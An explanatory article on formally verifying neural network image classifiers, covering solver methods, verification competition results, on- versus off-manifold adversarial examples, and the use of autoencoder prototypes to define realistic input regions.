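# Autoencoder prototypes and realistic inputs in the verification of neural network classifiers

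## What a verifier proves, and what an autoencoder learns

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about those labels for every input in some region, which testing single inputs cannot do. Such proofs matter most for networks in aircraft, cars and robots, where a rare wrong answer can cause serious harm. But the regions that are easiest to write down consist mostly of images that no camera would take, so a correct proof can cover few of the inputs the network receives in use. One line of research uses a second kind of network, the autoencoder, to help choose the region. An autoencoder learns from examples what realistic inputs look like.

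### The verification query

Handwritten digits are the field's standard small example. The MNIST dataset holds 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so one image is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier for these images is a function $f$ from 784 numbers to ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$$

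The function $f$ is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A verification query joins a condition $P$ on the input to a condition $Q$ on the output:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

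A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. In practice, it searches for a counterexample, an $x$ that satisfies $P$ but violates $Q$. If none exists, the property holds.

Most queries in the literature concern adversarial examples: inputs that differ from an ordinary image by a change too small to notice, and that the network nevertheless gets wrong. Local robustness is the absence of such inputs around one given image $x_0$:

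$$\text{for all } x:\quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x_0)$$

The L-infinity norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel, so the region is a box. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each of the 784 pixels may move up or down by a tenth of the brightness range, independently of all the others. (Other norms are possible; the Euclidean one gives a ball instead of a box.)

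Local robustness at every image in a test set still covers only those images and their close neighbours. Global robustness covers a whole input space or data distribution. No useful classifier would satisfy this property if $x_0$ could be any possible image. If we move in a straight line from an image the classifier labels 3 to one it labels 8, in steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, the label must change between one step and the next, and those two neighbours break the property. A usable definition therefore has to exclude some inputs. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, do this by counting only the inputs where the network's output is close to a tie between two classes and a human would still see a clear member of one of them.

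### Proof by constraint solving

One of the two main families of verifier treats the network as a set of equations. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values of the variables in a set of constraints, joined by "and" and "or", satisfy those constraints. Zhang and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver.

A network with a single ReLU neuron is enough to see how it goes. Let the input be one number $x$, let the neuron compute $h = \max(0, x)$, and let the two class scores be $h + 0.1$ and $0.5x$. At $x_0 = 0$ the scores are 0.1 and 0, so the answer is class 1. Does it stay class 1 for every $x$ within distance 1 of $x_0$? The solver receives the description of a counterexample:

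- $-1 \le x \le 1$
- either $x \ge 0$ and $h = x$, or $x < 0$ and $h = 0$
- $0.5x \ge h + 0.1$

The "or" in the second line gives two cases. If the neuron is on, then $h = x$ and the last line becomes $0.5x \ge x + 0.1$, so $x \le -0.2$, which contradicts $x \ge 0$. If the neuron is off, then $h = 0$ and the last line requires $x \ge 0.2$, which contradicts $x < 0$. Neither case has a solution, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. If the second score were $1.2x$ instead of $0.5x$, the first case would hold for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1. The solver could then return $x = 1$, where the scores are 1.1 and 1.2 and the answer has flipped.

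The number of cases makes verification hard. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on a collision course how to turn, has 300 neurons per network, which allows up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Most of them never occur, and good solvers rule out huge numbers at once, but the worst case is still exponential in $n$.

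### Proof by abstract interpretation

The other family passes the whole input region through the network at once, replacing the exact set of possible values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. If every point in the output layer's shape meets the output condition, so does the network's output for every input in the region.

The simplest shape is an interval. In the same one-neuron network, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $h$ lies in $[0, 1]$, the first score in $[0.1, 1.1]$ and the second in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. These ranges overlap, so the calculation does not prove the property, even though it is true. The second score reaches 0.5 only at $x = 1$, where the first score is 1.1, but separate intervals do not capture how the two scores vary together.

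Linear bounds keep it. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\max(0, x) \ge \alpha x$. The margin between the two scores therefore satisfies

$$h + 0.1 - 0.5x \;\ge\; (\alpha - 0.5)\,x + 0.1$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side can fall to $-0.4$, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the $x$ term vanishes, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere and the proof is complete without a case split.

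α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool of recent years, works along these lines. It adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent, and where they are still too loose it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones (a neuron on, the same neuron off) and bounds each separately. That split is the solver's "or" again, so the two families are less far apart than their names suggest. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, combines the search procedure of an SMT solver with abstraction to discard hopeless branches.

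### What the answers mean

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. The interval calculation above and the two-case argument are both sound, but only the two-case argument is complete. The developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research centre CEA-List, describe it as sound in general and complete for ReLU networks.

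"Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region, but it gives no information about inputs outside it. A counterexample is a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. It settles the query, but a single counterexample doesn't show how many others exist or whether similar inputs would occur in practice. "Unknown" means only that the bounds were too loose or that time ran out, so it gives no information about the network.

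In practice, verifiers can have bugs that make their proofs wrong. The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, includes a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples that ordinary search has trouble finding. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance in the benchmark has a counterexample, so any reported proof is probably due to a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on it and CORA reported 18. On a set of 200 image queries, a third tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs, 19 of which turned out to be wrong once the organisers allowed for rounding.

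The mathematics of verification assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and the competition's organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the 2026 rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The rules require a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly, and they specify the software that recomputes the output. The organisers would eventually like tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a user who accepts a "proved" result is also trusting the verifier's code.

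### What the tools can handle

In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in a larger set. Vibecheck came second that year with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

These totals mix very different problems. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on five of the benchmarks.

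| Benchmark | Numbers in one input | Region checked | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 5 | ranges of flight states | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 784 or 3,072 | a given set of inputs | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
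| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | a box around one image | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training (small photographs) | 3,072 or more | a box around one image | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The rows are not a random sample. The CIFAR-100 set excludes queries that a basic method could already prove, and the last benchmark deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

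When a network has only a handful of inputs, tools can prove a property over an entire state space, which is a global guarantee. ACAS Xu queries once took anything from seconds to days, and several tools now finish all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. When the input has hundreds or thousands of pixels, the usual query covers a box around one image, and a fair number of these queries still go unanswered. The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on an image network with 138 million weights, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, where every pixel could move by 1/255, it settled 125 of 200 queries (again after the proposers had removed the easy ones).

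The boxes are also small, and making a network robust inside them lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks trained to make proofs possible. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, one network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66.0%. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each pixel change by up to about 3% of the brightness range, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%.

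### Autoencoders and the shape of real data

If a box of that size is near the limit of what verifiers can handle with raw pixels, it matters a good deal which inputs the region contains. The second tool, an autoencoder, can help choose them.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an input to a short vector, the latent code, of perhaps ten or twenty numbers for a digit. The decoder $D$ turns a code back into a full-sized input. Training adjusts both so that the round trip changes the training images as little as possible on average, which is to say it minimises the reconstruction loss

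$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data (many implementations square the norm). Twenty numbers cannot record 784 arbitrary pixel values. They can record a digit quite well, because the decoder's weights come to hold what digits have in common and the code only has to specify how this one differs. Nobody needs to supply labels.

A plain autoencoder puts no constraint on where the codes fall, so there may be gaps between them, and a code from a gap can decode to a smudge. A variational autoencoder (VAE) discourages this. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder has to work from a random draw with that mean and spread. The loss gains a penalty for each coordinate,

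$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero exactly when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. This pulls the codes of the whole dataset towards a standard bell curve around the origin. Afterwards one can draw a fresh code from that bell curve, decode it, and usually get a plausible new digit.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) achieves the same end without an encoder. A generator turns random codes into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other until, if training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Without an encoder, there is no direct way to find the code that would produce a given real photograph, or to know whether one exists.

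All three rely on the idea that real data lie near a thin, low-dimensional part of input space, which researchers call the data manifold. An input on or very near the manifold is on-manifold, and one away from it is off-manifold. If each of the 784 pixels can take 256 grey levels, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. Real digits vary in comparatively few ways, such as slant, stroke thickness, size, position, whether the 7 has a bar and how far the loop of the 6 closes, so a short code can be enough to describe them. The term "manifold" is an idealisation, since a 1 probably has fewer ways to vary than an 8, and the classes may well form separate pieces.

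An L-infinity box fits the manifold badly. Most ways of changing 784 pixels independently add faint static to the digit, which takes it off the manifold. Sliding the same digit one pixel to the right turns some black pixels nearly white. A person would see no important difference, yet the L-infinity distance is close to 1, so a box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leaves the shifted digit out. Enlarging the box to include such shifts would also admit the static, and once the box covers the whole input space, the robustness property is bound to fail. Zhang and colleagues want the input condition to reflect the judgement of a human looking at the image, but no formula exists for that judgement. They instead use distance from a prototype, a typical image of the class that an autoencoder supplies. Any such substitute has to settle which inputs the condition $P$ should admit for a proof to apply to the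 images the classifier will actually receive.

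## Why results on off-manifold inputs can say little about use

For three reasons, a verifier's correct answer can reveal little about how a classifier will behave on real images.

The solver may return a counterexample made by adding noise to an image. Suppose a post office wants to know whether small changes to an image of a 3 can make its digit reader classify it as an 8. The solver returns the 3 with faint static added, each pixel set to exactly the value needed to cause the error. The counterexample is genuine, but no scanner will produce that pattern by chance, so it is a false alarm for the post office.

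The verifier may instead prove robustness in a small ball around a real image. The certificate is true, but the ball may contain hardly any other images that a scanner would produce.

The centre of the ball may also be unrealistic, such as a random point in pixel space or a smudge decoded from a gap in an autoencoder's latent space. The certificate is still true, but the ball may contain no real inputs.

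None of this makes a proof false. Write $R$ for the region and $M$ for the set of realistic inputs. Then

$$\big(\text{for all } x \in R:\ Q(f(x))\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{for all } x \in R \cap M:\ Q(f(x))\big)$$

A proof that a property holds throughout a region $R$ also covers the realistic inputs in that region, $R \cap M$, however much noise surrounds them. But $R \cap M$ may be tiny, and if it is empty, the property holds there only because there is nothing to check. A counterexample in $R$ may lie outside $R \cap M$, so a single noise image that violates the property is enough to block a proof even if every realistic input satisfies it. Removing the noise from $R$ gives a logically weaker statement that is more likely to be true.

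### How little of a perturbation runs along the manifold

A short calculation gives an idea of how much noise a box contains. Suppose that the real digits around an image $x_0$ form a 10-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Close to $x_0$ the surface is nearly flat, so 10 perpendicular directions stay on it and the other 774 leave it. Now change every pixel at random, independently and by the same rule, with up and down equally likely. Call the change $\delta$, and call the part of it that runs along the surface $\delta_\parallel$. On average no direction gets more of the change than any other, so each of the 784 receives 1/784 of the squared length, and

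$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \delta_\parallel \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}\right] = \frac{10}{784} \approx 1.3\%$$

A random perturbation of length 1 moves the image roughly 0.11 along the surface and 0.99 away from it.

This describes a typical point in the box, but a solver or an attack algorithm searches for the worst one. That point could in principle lie along the manifold, and only experiments can show where it lies.

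### Where adversarial examples lie

Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, so an early experiment used artificial data. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used points on a sphere as data and kept the attack on the sphere by rescaling each trial point to the right length. They found errors there, which counted against the idea that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold.

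Later work usually starts from an experiment by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they had generated the images, they knew the manifold exactly. They also used real images from EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CelebA (faces).

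They attacked 1,000 test images in the usual way, with a box of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and measured how far each adversarial example lay from the manifold. On FONTS they searched for the nearest image that the known process could generate. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about as long as the perturbation itself, and the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. For EMNIST they approximated the manifold more crudely, by the flat subspace through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

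The near right angle measured on EMNIST is what a random perturbation would give, since about 97% of such a perturbation's length lies outside a subspace of at most 50 dimensions. The measurement therefore shows only that the attack's perturbations were not particularly aligned with the ways in which real digits differ. FONTS provides better evidence because its manifold is exact.

Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold. For the real images they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class (a variational autoencoder whose output a discriminator also compares with real images) with a latent code of 10 numbers. With encoder $E$, decoder $D$ and true label $y$, they looked for the small change $\zeta$ to the code that most increased the classifier's loss $L$:

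$$\max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(f(D(E(x) + \zeta)),\, y\big)$$

Each class had its own decoder, which was meant to keep the true label fixed so that a 5 could not turn into a 6. The classifier still misclassified some decoded images, but these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also look different. For example, an 8 loses its tail, or a pullover loses its collar.

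Stutz and colleagues' most useful result for verification came from training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. On this account, on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes on new images, and robustness in a pixel box is a separate quantity. If so, pixel robustness is little help in predicting how often a network will misread new digits.

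That conclusion holds for a fixed design as the amount of data varies, but Stutz and colleagues say other designs and training methods may show a different relation. The link between on-manifold errors and test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoded errors were not close enough to real ones. On CelebA, most of the decoded faces were not very realistic.

### Later evidence for and against

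*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack restricted to an approximate local manifold turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, whereas an attack kept off the manifold produced low-level noise and needed a much smaller change.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) dispute the off-manifold account in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They attacked classifiers either by changing pixel values within a box or by changing the latent code of a generative model. An MNIST classifier that had been through adversarial training, where the training images include attacked ones, labelled 95.51% of digits correctly under the pixel attack but only 15.53% under the latent attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained the same way labelled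 50.18% of images correctly under the pixel attack and 8.51% under the latent attack.

The comparison is uneven, since a small change to a code can alter the picture a great deal, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be far from the original in pixels. But the MNIST figures still illustrate the small-ball problem. A strong attack inside the box rarely succeeded, so most of the decoded digits that fooled the network presumably lay outside it, and even a true certificate for the box would not have covered those digits.

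They also ran a fairer comparison, in which every attack had the same Euclidean budget. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.14% to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which training images of the class vary most, and to 22% with the 500 in which they vary least. With all 3,072 directions, it fell to about 5%. Attacks of equal size therefore work in both kinds of direction, and slightly better in the realistic ones. Still, 500 is a very generous number of directions for a manifold, and much of the disagreement with the earlier experiments is probably due to how many directions count as on-manifold.

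An estimate of that number appears in work by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They compared the photographs in a class with all the inputs that a network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence. To sample those inputs, they started from random static and adjusted it until the confidence passed 90%. They then computed an effective number of dimensions

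$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the collection along its $j$-th principal direction. This is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if it spreads evenly over all of them. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class it came to about 10, and a second method gave about 20. For the inputs that a standard network confidently put in the class it was about 3,060, and nearly all of them looked like static. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, but even the best stayed at around 250.

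Each search started from static and stopped at the first success, so the samples must have kept much of that static. The figure of 3,060 therefore describes the confident inputs nearest to noise better than the whole set of confident inputs. Still, it means that a standard network confidently misclassifies some input close to practically any noise image. A solver that searches the whole image space will find many false alarms, and a certificate around a random centre may well guarantee that the network keeps giving static the same wrong label, such as "cat".

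*GeoDetect* (2026) adds support from models that handle images and text together, where attacks shift a model's internal codes into directions that clean images rarely use. It is still unclear why networks are vulnerable to such attacks, but for verification the cause matters less than where the counterexamples lie. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks store more features than they have neurons, so that many small, unrelated changes add up to a large one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the change needed to fool a classifier shrinks as image resolution grows, but does not establish whether the geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

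### Real images outside every provable box

The usual certificate, as in De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), covers a box around one data point. One might hope that enough such boxes would cover the images a classifier receives in use.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) gives an example from MNIST. The closest training image to a test image of a 1 is at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294, but an adversarial example that the network labels 8 is only 0.2 from the same training image. Any box around the training image that is large enough to include the test image also includes the adversarial example. It is therefore false that the network labels every image in the box 1, so no verifier can prove it.

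The example is typical. In every class, even the two most similar MNIST images are more than 0.05 apart, which was the largest radius used for these networks in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues report that 0% of test images fall inside provable boxes around training images.

Their remedy is to define the region by what happens inside the network. Inputs of one class tend to switch many of the same ReLU neurons on and off. For a class $\ell$ and a threshold $\delta$ (here a fraction, not a perturbation), they collect two sets of neurons:

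- $A$, the neurons that are on for at least a fraction $\delta$ of the training images of class $\ell$
- $D$, the neurons that are on for at most a fraction $1 - \delta$ of them

An input follows the activation pattern if every neuron in $A$ is on and every neuron in $D$ is off. All other neurons can be either on or off. The verification query is whether the network assigns every input that follows the pattern to class $\ell$, and it uses no reference image or radius. Any verifier that accepts constraints on neurons can handle this query, and the pattern makes verification easier because the neurons in $A$ and $D$ need no case splits.

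The verifier Marabou proved the property over the entire image space for the digit 1 and $\delta = 0.99$. The pattern for the 1 covers 959 of its 1,135 test images (84%). The other digits' patterns cover 71% to 82% of their test images, but Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole space only for the 1.

With the threshold at $\delta = 1$, the pattern contains fewer neurons and 99% of the test 1s follow it, but it is too loose for a proof. Even within 0.2 of the training image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers. At $\delta = 0.90$, only 11% of the test 1s follow the pattern.

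Patterns can also be combined with boxes. Geng and colleagues took seven competition queries on MNIST that have known counterexamples. When they added the pattern as a condition, Marabou proved six of them at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10 it proved three of seven at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, though each of those queries excluded only one wrong class.

Covering 84% of unseen images is a great improvement on covering none, but the guarantee is odd because checking whether a new image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already reveals the network's answer. The proof adds that the pattern never occurs with a different answer, but it does not show that the image is really a 1. The evidence for that is statistical. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits follow the pattern for 1 at $\delta = 0.99$. The pattern does not exclude noise either. Geng and colleagues note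 that the regions contain both "garbage and good images", so activation patterns improve the coverage of real inputs without defining what a realistic input is.

### How many generated tests are invalid

Software testers encountered the false-alarm problem independently. Their tools generate inputs that make a network fail, and someone then has to check whether each failure matters.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked three such tools on eight digit classifiers. They trained a VAE on the same data as the classifiers and counted a test as invalid if the VAE gave it too low a probability. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid, and its search is the closest of the three to a verifier's because it adapts symbolic execution from ordinary software testing. Invalid tests also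 made testing look more thorough than it was. In one case, 100 valid tests activated 69% of a network's neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

All of this relies on the VAE to determine which inputs are valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had people judge validity too, by asking 220 crowd workers what each image from five generators showed, if anything. The table compares some of their results with those of the VAE check from Dola and colleagues. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs.

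| Data | Generator | What it changes | Valid by the VAE check | Valid to people | Original label kept (of the valid ones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | pixels | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | pixels | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | latent code | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | latent code | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | latent code | 100% | 60% | 83% |

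DLFuzz adds slight noise to digits. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so the VAE check rejected most of the noisy ones, but people could read them easily. An input can therefore be off-manifold and still have an obvious right answer. The share of invalid tests in the earlier study is probably too high if "invalid" means "meaningless to a human".

Sinvad has the opposite weakness. It searches the latent space of a generative model, so its images look like the training data, but many no longer show the digit the search started from. People gave the original label to only 9% of its valid house-number images. For the rest, the network's supposed mistake may have been the correct label. On ImageNet, the VAE check accepted every image from every generator, including some that people could not recognise as any real object.

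Across all the data, two automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time. The samples were small (100 images per tool for digits, 20 for ImageNet, all starting from a 5 or a pizza), so the individual percentages are rough. They still suggest that a region built from an autoencoder needs two separate checks, one for whether its images are realistic and one for whether they still belong to the class the property assumes.

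### Attackers can leave the manifold

So far, the inputs have come from an ordinary camera or scanner. The argument changes when people tamper with inputs, which certified robustness was originally developed to defend against.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet provide security even on those terms. A certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is right, since a classifier that gives the same answer to everything has a certificate for every input. It also doesn't show that nobody has already tampered with the image. If an attacker has altered a 3 so that the network classifies it as an 8, the altered image can have its own certificate, which guarantees the wrong answer.

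The radius is also hard to interpret. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 might contain all the data or no other clean sample, which is again the problem of coverage. An attacker can also change the type of perturbation. In 784 dimensions, the largest L-infinity box inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 has $\varepsilon = 0.5/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.018$, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02 is already outside the certificate. Rotations and shifts usually fall outside it too. Anyone who can see the certificates also learns where not to look for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues accept that some protection is better than none, but think that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences.

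These complaints are that certificates cover too little, so they don't support leaving out unrealistic inputs. An attacker who can edit the pixels has no reason to keep to realistic images, and needs only one input that works. For a bank that reads cheques from uploaded files, a 3 with carefully chosen static is a real threat. Robustness on the manifold gave practically no protection off it for one MNIST classifier that Xiao and colleagues tested. The classifier, which was trained against latent attacks, labelled 96.78% of digits correctly under such attacks and 2.11% under the ordinary pixel attack.

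According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), the off-manifold part of a perturbation tends to exploit quirks of the network it was made for and often fails against a different one. This makes off-manifold attacks harder to use for an attacker who can't examine the target, but they can still succeed. Whether the input condition should allow noise therefore depends on who supplies the inputs. Excluding noise removes false alarms when nobody is trying to cause an error, but when somebody is, it excludes the easiest attacks from the verification.

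## How an autoencoder turns a class of images into prototypes

Zhang and colleagues wanted their solver to return only inputs that a person would recognise. In DeepGlobal, the earlier verification framework they built on, the solver first found an input with the required property, and an autoencoder then helped to make that input more realistic while keeping the property. This could be very slow, and it could not work when every input with the property was meaningless. Zhang and colleagues instead work out what a typical member of each class looks like before the solver starts.

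They first train an autoencoder, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, on the training images. For each class $i$ they then encode all of its training images $X_i$, average the codes, and decode the average:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} E(x), \qquad P_i = D(c_i)$$

The image $P_i$ is the prototype of the class. The solver considers only the meaningful region, which consists of the inputs within a chosen pixel distance $r$ of the prototype. This radius is generally much larger than the $\varepsilon$ of local robustness, because the region is meant to hold many different 7s, not just one 7 with invisible changes. The solver receives the prototype as 784 fixed numbers, so the encoder and decoder add no neurons to the problem.

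Zhang and colleagues trained one autoencoder on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST. In both, the encoder and decoder are two-layer ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons, and the code has 64 numbers. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) and minimised the mean squared error between each image and its reconstruction. These are plain autoencoders, so there may be gaps between the codes.

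A code of 64 numbers is probably long enough for digits. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) passed test images through variational autoencoders of different sizes and checked whether a classifier still labelled the results correctly. Accuracy fell when the code had fewer than about ten numbers, and varied little above that. The short codes failed on unusual images. For example, one unusual 7 was reconstructed as a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the network. The autoencoder can therefore lose a rare style before any averaging.

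### Averaging codes instead of pixels

Averaging the images themselves would be simpler, but the strokes lie in different places in different images of the same digit. Two 1s that lean in opposite directions average to a faint X. If the autoencoder has learned to represent slant, the average of their codes can decode to one upright 1.

*Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) illustrates the difference with pairs of images. Mixing their pixels gives an image that looks like a cross-fade between two film shots, whereas mixing their codes gives one that looks much more like a single real object. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) reports smooth changes from a 7 to an 8 with a plain autoencoder, the type that Zhang and colleagues use.

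The benefit depends on the decoder being nonlinear. If it were linear, $D(z) = Wz + b$, then for any $n$ codes

$$D\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j D(z_j)$$

and the prototype would be the pixel average of the reconstructions, as blurred as before. A ReLU decoder can do better because its neurons switch off. Suppose that one hidden neuron draws the bar across a 7. Its input before the ReLU is 2 for barred sevens, which make up a fifth of the class, and $-1$ for plain ones. At the average code its input is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.4$, so the neuron is off and the prototype has no bar. The pixel average would show a grey bar at a fifth of full strength.

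The result is a clean image of the majority style. But if half the sevens had bars, the neuron's input at the average code would be 0.5, and the prototype would have a bar at a quarter of its normal strength, fainter than anyone writes it.

### Plain sevens and barred sevens

A worse failure can occur when the average code falls where the decoder has had no training. For example, suppose each image has a code of two numbers, and the class contains six sevens, three plain and three barred. The plain sevens have codes around $(-2, 0)$, at $(-2.2, 0)$, $(-2, 0.2)$ and $(-1.8, -0.2)$. The barred sevens have codes around $(2, 0)$, at $(1.8, 0.1)$, $(2, -0.3)$ and $(2.2, 0.2)$. The average of all six codes is $(0, 0)$, and no seven has a code near it.

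Suppose the decoder draws the stem of a plain seven with a neuron that computes $\max(0, -z_1)$ and the stem of a barred seven with one that computes $\max(0, z_1)$, where $z_1$ is the first number of the code. Each neuron works well on its own group, but at $(0, 0)$ both neurons output 0, so the prototype has no stem. Training doesn't correct this if no training image has a code near $(0, 0)$. However, the same autoencoder also encodes the other nine digits, and if some of the 9s have codes near $(0, 0)$, the "prototype of 7" will be a clean 9.

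*Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) points out that a straight line between two codes may cross low-density regions, where the generator has had little training. In the experiments of *From Points to Spheres*, small changes to a code barely affected the image, but large ones degraded it and could turn it completely black.

Zhang and colleagues mention the two ways of writing a 7 themselves, and their remedy is K-means clustering. K-means divides a set of points into $K$ groups by repeating two steps: it assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, then moves each centre to the average of its points. With $K = 2$ it separates the six sevens even if both initial centres are on plain sevens, at $(-2.2, 0)$ and $(-1.8, -0.2)$. The second centre is nearest to all three barred sevens as well as the plain one it started on, so it moves to $(1.05, -0.05)$, while the first moves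 to $(-2.1, 0.1)$. In the next round, the plain seven in the second group is nearer to the first centre and changes groups. The centres then move to $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ and stay there. Decoding them gives one plain and one barred seven.

Zhang and colleagues use ten clusters per class, which gives 100 prototypes for MNIST, the only dataset for which they show them. They report no solver results for these prototypes, and several choices remain open:

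- They do not say whether K-means compares pixels or codes. Images that are close in pixels may have scattered codes, and then the average code of a cluster can still fall in a gap.
- Every class gets ten clusters, although a 1 probably varies less than a 4.
- K-means can settle on different groups from different starting points.
- It puts every image in some cluster, so a mislabelled or illegible digit still pulls on an average.

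Even within one compact cluster, the average code is unusual. If 64 coordinates vary independently, each with spread $\sigma$, a typical code lies about $\sqrt{64}\,\sigma = 8\sigma$ from the centre, and almost none lie close to it. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) compares this distribution to a soap bubble.

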